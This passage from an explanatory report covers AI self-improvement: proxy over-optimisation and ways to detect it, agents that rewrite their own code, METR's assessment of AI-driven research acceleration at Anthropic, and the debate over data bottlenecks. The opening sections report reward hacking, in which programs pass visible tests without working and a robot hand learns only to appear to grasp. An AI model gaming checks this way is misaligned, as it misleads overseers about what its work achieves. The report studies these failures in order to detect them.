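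Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, so some of the gap must come from models trying and failing to make a large program work. Whatever the cause, a signal based on the visible tests would have accepted programs that didn't work.

Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, because each decision to keep or reject a version reveals a little information about the test. A program that guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions and keeps the best of 1,000 attempts scores about 66%. A developer can save a hidden test for rare, final checks, but then it can't guide each cycle.

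Fresh tasks solve this and also delay saturation, but someone has to produce them. In the case of human preferences, Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final true score rises by

βd log k

Ten rounds therefore add 2.3βd, while going from ten to twenty adds only another 0.7βd. The estimate assumes each new reward model is as good as the first, and the extra rounds do not reduce random errors in the feedback. Gui's results suggest another limit, since new problems stopped models from obtaining the answers but not from trying to.

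Several independent signals can catch errors that one would miss. If two judges each accept 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both. If each also rejects 10% of helpful changes, the pair accepts only 81% of them. The protection disappears when the judges make the same mistakes, as the thumbs data and the A/B test did for GPT-4o. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

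Developers can also look for faults in the tests before a system finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past cases of reward hacking into eight recurring flaws and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants deliberate weaknesses in 89 programming environments so that software can automatically detect when an agent exploits one. Planted weaknesses catch only the kinds of cheating their designers expected. Training a model to avoid them might also teach it to recognise them, which would make them unreliable as a test.

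People can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers and METR's maintainers did. The main limit is their time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of outputs, a reviewer must read about 300 outputs, which takes 75 hours at 15 minutes each. A system that changes itself every hour would need dozens of reviewers. People can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Still, almost all the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed lets a person audit the results.

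Developers can limit optimisation without a new judge, either by stopping training early or by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early and did not produce a better model at any given distance from the starting point. Limiting optimisation means giving up some improvement, but by their first formula, stopping halfway to the peak gives up only a quarter of the maximum. It is hard to know where the peak is, because finding it requires some measurement of the true target.

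Limiting how far a system moves in each cycle doesn't limit how far it moves in total. Suppose the true score peaks three units from the starting point, and each cycle moves the system one unit in the same direction. The first three cycles raise the true score, but the fourth lowers it, even though that step is no larger than the others and still raises the proxy score. To keep improving, the system needs new information about the target as well as smaller steps.

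## Are AI systems compounding their own improvement today?

A system compounds its own improvement when each better version is also better at producing the next one. Small agents that rewrite their own programs show some signs of this, but their runs are short and the language model inside them stays the same. Outside evaluators estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before late 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. It is much less clear whether the speed-up will keep growing.

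### Agents that rewrite their own programs

SICA's results left open whether the original agent could have made all the edits just as well. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a control. Its coding agent began with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, a program picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The modified agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

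In the control, the original agent made every edit, while the archive and selection worked as before. Scores rose early but soon levelled off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks in the study. This suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents. It also partly addresses He's finding that selection among useless changes could produce a similar rise, because the control had the same selection and did worse. But each run is expensive and takes about two weeks, so it would be hard to repeat the comparison often enough to rule out luck.

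Most of the gain remained on other tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to select it, up from 14%. On the full benchmark it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%, so the gain was about a third smaller. The agent that evolved only on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot. The improvements also worked with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

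Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that programs better will also be better at modifying itself, since that is a programming task. This is only partly true of their system. As *Hyperagents* (2026) explains, people wrote a fixed procedure that turned the test logs into instructions for the next change. Better programming could help an agent carry out those instructions, but it didn't change the procedure that produced them. *Hyperagents* describes a successor whose agents can rewrite that procedure too.

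The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents. A search that always built on the highest score would have abandoned that line. A team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the team introduced in 2025, is designed to address this problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the team's alternative measure, clade-level metaproductivity, which rates an agent by the combined results of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of tasks and its descendants average 46%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 52%. The new measure would favour B, even though A has the higher score.

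To decide which agent to modify next, the program turns each family's record into a range of plausible success rates, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the family with the highest draw. A family with five successes in ten attempts has a much wider range than one with 33 in 60, so it still wins some of the draws. The team also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the program has to estimate it from descendants that already exist, so a new agent's value takes time to estimate. Finding promising ancestors more effectively doesn't show that later agents are generally better at making improvements than earlier ones.

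In July 2026 Weco, a company that makes AI agents for machine-learning research, reported an eight-day run of a system called AIDE², in which one agent repeatedly redesigned another, called AIDE, over 100 steps. According to the blog Noqta, the system rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and found seven successively better versions. Luck alone could explain some of these improvements. If the starting agent and 100 new versions were all equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the first new version would have a one in two chance of setting a record, the next one in three, and so on, for an average of about four records.

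On held-out benchmarks, which give stronger evidence, the run's best agents beat the version that Weco's staff had improved over two years. But this compares the agents at their ordinary work. To demonstrate compounding, Weco would have to put a winning agent in charge of the redesigning and find that it makes progress faster than the original did. The redesigning also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents under test ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model. Much of the skill therefore came from outside the agents that improved.

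### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI companies can change everything these agents leave fixed, including the model's weights, training data and training method. But people still take part in every cycle, so the question is how much AI speeds up the cycle.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its methods and findings. METR's team of about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

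METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure applies to well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how this relates to broader real-world ability.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

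METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6. With the estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives 1.3.

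This is still a long way from a system that builds its successor alone. METR found that AI could not yet make major advances in the most critical parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

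Readers cannot check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment for the work, but it acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

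One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that it went against expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's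 July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Other companies have published less on this question. Willison (2026) points to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which describes how much the company's researchers use coding agents, and to an essay on recursive self-improvement by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Heavy use shows adoption, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the next model will arrive. Google DeepMind has measured an effect on the training of its own models, but AlphaEvolve saved only 1%.

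### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they may now work about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra attributes progress to better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms already contributed two-thirds of progress, algorithmic progress has to rise only 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty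 about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need chips to test their algorithms. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas relationship in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. Under that assumption, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster without extra chips would take four to nine times as much labour, because the labour required grows with the square of the speed-up.

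Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace. For example, if several months of fast progress had made the remaining ideas twice as hard to find, a fivefold speed-up at the start would have to be tenfold by now. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

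Tenfold here means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Adding nine colleagues for each researcher would achieve much less.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of labour. If labour counted for a third, as in the salary-based estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a two- to threefold rise in algorithmic progress would take eight to 27 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If labour counted for two-thirds, it would take about three to five times as much. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a formula from Greenblatt in which labour counts for 55%, and found that doubling the overall pace of research takes only a 3.5-fold speed-up of researchers. That formula doesn't treat training compute separately or adjust for ideas that have already become harder to find. Two METR researchers can therefore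 infer a speed-up of anywhere from 3.5 to ten times from the same doubled pace, depending on what they include.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from their internal models, close to the tenfold estimate. How strongly this supports the estimate depends on how reliable such reports are.

### Counting code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

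Kwa estimated how much an eightfold rise in code would increase research output if the new code were as good as the old. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that research output depends equally on code and other work. Output then rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level, the square root of eight. The result hardly changes under different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work.

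| How easily code replaces other research work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

How much faster researchers must code to produce eight times the code depends on how well code substitutes for thinking. If it is a poor substitute, they will spend the time they save on thinking, so only an enormous speed-up would yield that much code, and it would free up a great deal of time. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough.

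The weak point is the assumption that new code is as useful as old code. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, people wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines per task, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and researchers' output has roughly doubled. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project. Kwa's central estimate, allowing for both problems, is about 2.5. Greenblatt's formula converts this to an overall research speed-up of about 1.7, close to the 1.6 implied by METR's later assessment.

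Code volume is probably more informative at Anthropic than at a company that rewards it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have less reason to pad their code. Code also has to pass review before it is useful, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

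METR's developer trial is the main reason for doubt. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. On average, the developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. They overestimated its effect by a factor of nearly 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to a little under threefold. Anthropic's error may be different, however. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with AI, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic, and the tools have improved greatly since early 2025.

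Repeating the trial has become difficult. In a February progress report, METR (2026) announced new data on how AI speeds up developers and work on better ways to measure the speedup. But Kwa explains that METR could not run a proper randomised trial, which requires developers to do some tasks without AI, because developers now prefer working with AI so strongly. If those who benefit most refuse to take part, or keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial, the estimated speedup will be too low.

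In May, METR (2026) published a survey of engineers and researchers. Respondents said AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap would make sense if people spend some of the time they save on less valuable work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

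Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical staff depend heavily on how the question is worded. As a stricter test, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could fit four hours of work into every hour. A fourfold speed-up in this sense is very unlikely, according to the article. A researcher who does half of the job four times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast.

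METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results were weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Staff estimates can still show a trend if the same people answer the same question repeatedly, because a constant bias would cancel out. The rise from fourfold in March to twelvefold in November doesn't meet that standard, since the earlier figure comes from a poll and the later one from informal reports.

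### Benchmark indices

An index such as AECI measures the models themselves, so it doesn't depend on how productive people feel. It combines many tests, which reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them. But a company can tune its models to common benchmarks, and the index may then rise without a matching rise in ability.

According to METR, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in its August estimate because its most concrete tests had stopped capturing further gains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in public models, whose research-related abilities are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. If a test can no longer register improvement, the true acceleration may be greater than the index suggests.

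The index also doesn't show why it rose. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, about when companies began to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. An acceleration as large as the one METR measured can therefore come from a new training method. Attributing METR's acceleration to AI depends on METR's other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Epoch AI also warned that the 2024 acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

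Tests of research ability are more relevant to compounding. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad decision and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Newer models seem to be better at correcting bad decisions, but they don't yet match researchers' good ones. The judge may also miss the same problems as the models it judges.

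Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents were very good at raising a well-defined score, but only part of that gain would have helped build the next Claude.

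### A lasting speed-up or a growing one

If a company doubled its pace once and stayed there, it would make six years' progress at the old rate in three years. If another company's pace doubled every year, it would make two years' progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, or 14 in total. After one year, the two companies would look the same because both would have made two years' progress.

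METR has data for about one year of faster progress, and its interval for the average speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace had risen from 1.6 times the old rate in the first half of the year to 2.2 times in the second, the average would still be 1.9, and both halves would lie within that interval. Commenting on METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a single jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by steady growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's version also includes faster growth after the jump.

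Some evidence suggests that the speed-up is growing. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and eight times in the next two quarters. Under Kwa's square-root rule, researchers' output would have risen to 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times its old level. But the percentage gains shrank each quarter, and some of the early rise may reflect wordier code. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration on AECI from about 1.7 to 1.9.

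If each further gain takes more work, as in Cotra's argument about harder ideas, AI must contribute more every month just to maintain a constant doubled pace. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at improving their successors while progress stopped accelerating. Progress speeds up if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of such compounding would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

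Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold that allows a rough check on this extrapolation. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each point on the capabilities index has to raise research effort by about 15%, or about 7% with a more generous estimate of algorithmic progress. If staff reports are right, researchers' speedup tripled from fourfold in March to twelvefold in November. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, which dprkay reads from METR's graph, AECI would have risen about 19 points in those eight months. If AECI has the same scale as the public index, each point would have raised researchers' speed by about 6%. Total research effort would have risen by less, because it also depends on chips for experiments.

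## Could self-improvement inside a data centre produce ability in the rest of the world?

The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic was in building AI models, and the scores behind it came from well-specified tasks. If such a speed-up compounded inside a data centre, the resulting system would not necessarily be able to cure diseases, run factories or win elections. Some of its ability would probably carry over to such work. Learning methods developed on artificial tasks also work on other tasks, though usually less well, and a better learner needs less real data for each new skill. People still disagree about whether gathering that data would take months or many years.

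### Thinking and waiting

The dispute is older than language models. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a civilisation in which people as intelligent as Einstein are common. Stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second, and stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists have ten years to study each such message. They conclude that the messages are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space and work out much of the physics that moves those objects.

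Yudkowsky argues that people use very little of the information in what they observe. In his view, a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from observations, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks even a civilisation of Einsteins would fall far short of it.

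The story also contains evidence for the other side. After years of work on the first message, two theories remain, one about objects in space and one about a cellular automaton. Years of thought could not decide between them, but the first 128 bits of the second message, about two minutes of new observation, favour the theory about objects in space.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made the opposite case in the same year in *Thinkism*, an essay on the blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run fast, he says, but someone still has to check it against real cells, which don't speed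 up with the simulation.

These positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky's is about how much a mind can learn from each observation and Kelly's is about how long the next observation takes. An AI that learned everything possible from each drug trial would need fewer trials, but each would last as long as before. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, but his prediction that the singularity will always stay out of reach goes too far, because progress in mathematics, programming and parts of AI research doesn't depend on slow experiments.

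### Reed's argument for deployment

In a May 2026 essay, Reed applied a similar objection to current AI. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that AI would then quickly surpass people in every other field.

The first premise is that skill needs practice. AI systems have outscored law graduates on the bar exam while losing at noughts and crosses. Reed thinks this unevenness mostly reflects what their training let them practise. Companies build many of the practice environments for reinforcement learning one at a time. At Mechanize, which makes them, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if skills spread easily from task to task, companies would have shown it by now.

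Some skills transfer between subjects. The model in *Absolute Zero* improved greatly at mathematics while practising only programming. But both subjects require exact reasoning with checkable answers, so this result is weak evidence that skills such as negotiation would improve too.

Reed argues that outside programming, most tasks leave no record of the work itself, only descriptions, commentary and advice. Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game *Dominion*, for example, without playing it well. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency, or needing less data to acquire a skill, would not help if there were no relevant data. To show what other fields lack, Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching the current level would have taken tens of billions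 of hours of human labour.

"Zero" is too strong for many tasks, because descriptions also contain information. In the protein experiments, what GPT-5 had read gave it a head start, though it still needed the trials.

The third premise is that simulation cannot fill the gap. One reason is Goodhart's law, which implies that a system that improves against its own benchmarks may only appear to get better. Reed asks how Claude 8 could tell, from a benchmark for becoming president, whether it had made Claude 9 better at winning elections. A more speculative reason, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that people reveal what they want through their choices in a market, and the data don't exist until they choose. Reed's example is the board game *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about twelve hours. Plans made over several weeks tend to fail in the first five minutes because the other players do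 something unexpected.

This last reason applies to business, politics and war, where success depends on how other people respond. It is much weaker for a bridge or a battery. Even in markets, people's past choices help predict their future ones, although they are least useful for products unlike any people have seen.

Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves, before those models can surpass people at most tasks. Progress would then depend on customers and data owners, who have more bargaining power than they realise. Reed still expects superintelligence, but thinks it will take longer and arrive more publicly.

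### A better learner instead of more data

Forethought, a research organisation, accepts in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) that automating the economy with today's methods would take enormous amounts of data. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads or hears. But Forethought expects AI researchers inside a data centre to invent a far more efficient learning method, which could let AI systems learn each job from about as much experience as a person needs.

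The reply depends on a distinction between a trained network and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's method, for example, can train separate networks for different games. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind current language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved in people who hunted on the savanna, and their descendants use it for string theory. Forethought therefore expects a learning method developed on digital tasks to work on physical ones, even if the networks it trained in the data centre do not.

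Human learning is the most striking of these examples, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Evolution tested human brains in the physical world for a very long time before people applied them to symbols. An AI system trained in a data centre would have to go the other way, from symbols to the physical world. People also designed most modern jobs for other people to learn, so we should expect human learning to suit them.

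Forethought still expects the new learner to need real data, and estimates how long collecting it would take. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow that person. Forethought guesses that, in competitive industries, AI could learn to automate most work within a year of the end of a software intelligence explosion.

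Such recordings would contain skills that people already have, but not a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which is one of Reed's examples. Distinguishing existing skills from new discoveries resolves part of the disagreement. Months of recordings might be enough to automate an existing job, while a new discovery could still require years of trials. The news site Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that both sides mostly accept the delay for new discoveries.

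Reed told Transformer that the schedule is too short even for existing jobs. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each action, months would pass before training could begin, the first attempt would fail, and engineers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects such delays to add several years. Self-driving cars are the usual precedent. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but companies have needed decades because safety limits how quickly each version can learn on the road. The 20 hours leave out the teenager's previous sixteen or so years of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Still, the example shows that a system with the right preparation can learn efficiently.

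Companies might also refuse to share their data. Forethought gives the example of three firms in the sandwich industry that earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third firm takes $4 because its data are now scarce. Each firm would rather hold out for $4 than accept an equal share of $3, so all three may hold out and keep earning $1. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts could solve this, since a company could have an AI trained on its records without benefiting its rivals. However, the AI would learn more slowly than it would from pooled data.

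### How well learning methods transfer

Researchers have tested this transfer directly by having a computer discover a learning rule. The rule is a program or small network that uses an agent's actions and rewards to compute how to change the agent. Researchers then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents on games that were not used to discover it.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a learning rule that was discovered using only toy environments but also worked, to a useful degree, on Atari video games. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a much stronger successor, DiscoRL. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the research, DiscoRL outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and also worked on three unfamiliar benchmarks. A version discovered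 on a wider variety of environments was stronger still. These results support Forethought's main claim, but people designed the games, and the benefit of more varied environments also supports Reed's view that a learning method needs a varied set of problems.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) removed human designers from most of this process. Its training games were sixteen random neural networks, each with a state of 32 numbers and four possible actions. An agent earned rewards for following a randomly generated strategy and for reaching states that another random network scored highly. The learning rule discovered on these games outperformed its untrained version in all six human-designed games tested, including a lunar landing simulation and *Space Invaders*. An AI system inside a data centre can therefore learn something about how to learn without using human-made tasks.

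However, the rule helped less on games that were less like its training games. On four new games from the same random generator, it closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard hand-designed method. On the six human-designed games, it closed an average of about 43% of the gap between its untrained version and DQN, with a range of 19% to 65%. Gaspard's results come from one discovery run, which used roughly 150 times less experience than an early version of DiscoRL, so more training might narrow the difference. The random games were also short and gave rewards at every step, so they offered little practice at planning far ahead.

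None of these tests included people or other learners that adapt, which is where Reed expects simulation to fail. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested the DiscoRL rule on two agents that learned together. Training raised the pair's joint score in a short navigation task by 1.07 points. When they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 points lower than before any training, because the agent had adapted to the particular partner it learned with.

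The rule transferred better in other tests. In a cooking game, agents trained with it scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a hand-designed method. In the navigation task, it also overtook the hand-designed method with eight times as much training. But all the partners were programs in a simulator, and customers or voters may adapt in ways that no simulated partner does.

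### Two slowdowns and an equal handicap

In its reply, Forethought also discusses progress inside the data centre and accepts that a shortage of human data would slow it in two ways.

One is data quality. Companies now improve their training data largely by paying experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Such experts are already in short supply. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, told Transformer that only so many top specialists are available to hire and that rushing the work produces "slop". Once AI is better than the experts, it can no longer improve by copying them and has to construct better examples itself, by thinking for longer and checking the results. Forethought expects this to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but the process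 takes more effort than copying an expert.

The other slowdown, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", comes from new techniques. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist, and a few papers won't be enough for a system that needs many examples to learn. AI could match human researchers on existing techniques and then fall behind them on the ones it invents. It could write its own tutorials and practice problems, but this would take extra work and computing power.

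Forethought argues that neither slowdown prevents acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose the first step of progress takes 12 months and each later step takes three-quarters as long as the one before. All the steps together then take 48 months. The table shows what happens with different slowdowns.

| Handicap | First three steps, in months | All steps together |
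|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 9, 6.75 | 48 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 13.5, 10.1 | 72 months |
| Starts at 50% longer, and the multiplier grows by a fifth each step | 18, 16.2, 14.6 | 180 months |
| Starts at 50% longer, and the multiplier grows by half each step | 18, 20.3, 22.8 | No limit |
| Every step waits three extra months for results | 15, 12, 9.75 | No limit |

The arithmetic supports Forethought when the handicap is constant. Each step takes 50% longer, but the steps still shorten at the same rate. If each step doubles ability, a constant handicap lowers k in the growth equation and leaves the returns exponent r at about 1.4. If the multiplier on step time grows by a fifth each step, r falls to about 1.15. If it grows by half, r falls to about 0.83, and each step takes longer than the last. In this example, the steps stop shortening once the multiplier grows by a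 third or more per step.

The last row differs because real-world feedback often adds a fixed wait instead of multiplying the work. The steps keep getting shorter but never fall below three months. Growth approaches a steady exponential, as in Ord's analysis of minimum cycle times. Forethought's argument doesn't cover this case, which matters most for abilities that depend on slow experiments.

Whether the handicap stays constant depends on its cause. The loss of human examples seems to happen only once, when a system can no longer improve by copying experts. Forethought even describes a case in which r rises. If data have already become harder to improve as they approached human quality, this has already slowed past progress, and the slowdown would end once AI passed the human level. The paradigm tax might also shrink as learning methods improve, because a system that could learn from one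 good explanation wouldn't need a large body of literature.

Checking, by contrast, may become a greater handicap as AI systems improve, wherever nothing better than human judgement or a learned judge is available, because people can judge work slightly beyond their own ability more easily than work far beyond it. In a small example from the knights-and-knaves experiments, the advantage of true answers over a model's own verdicts grew when training moved to larger puzzles.

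The evidence therefore favours a roughly constant handicap where a program can check the results, as in mathematics, code and the parts of AI research that aim for faster training. A growing handicap seems more likely in research judgement, strategy and most work with people. Nobody has measured either handicap. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

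Reed and Forethought both think that much of the past progress researchers credit to better algorithms may have come from better data. If so, forecasts that extend the past trend assume that data will keep improving, which it may not. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests that would isolate the role of data in software gains. One such test could train an older method on today's data. If it did almost as well as a current method, most of the gain would have come from the data.

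Another problem is that the explosion is supposed to produce the efficient learner, but the AI systems doing the research that starts it would not yet learn that efficiently. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which may require human-level sample efficiency. Forethought expects AI to compensate at first with speed, numbers and constant checking, while people keep the parts of the job for which data are scarce. It also accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

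### Judging a learner without its tasks

Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could tell which of two learning methods is better without real problems to try them on. Forethought proposes developing a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, and repeating until it transfers well. A method that worked on mathematics might next be tested on learning accounting software or *World of Warcraft*, with a few real jobs as a final check.

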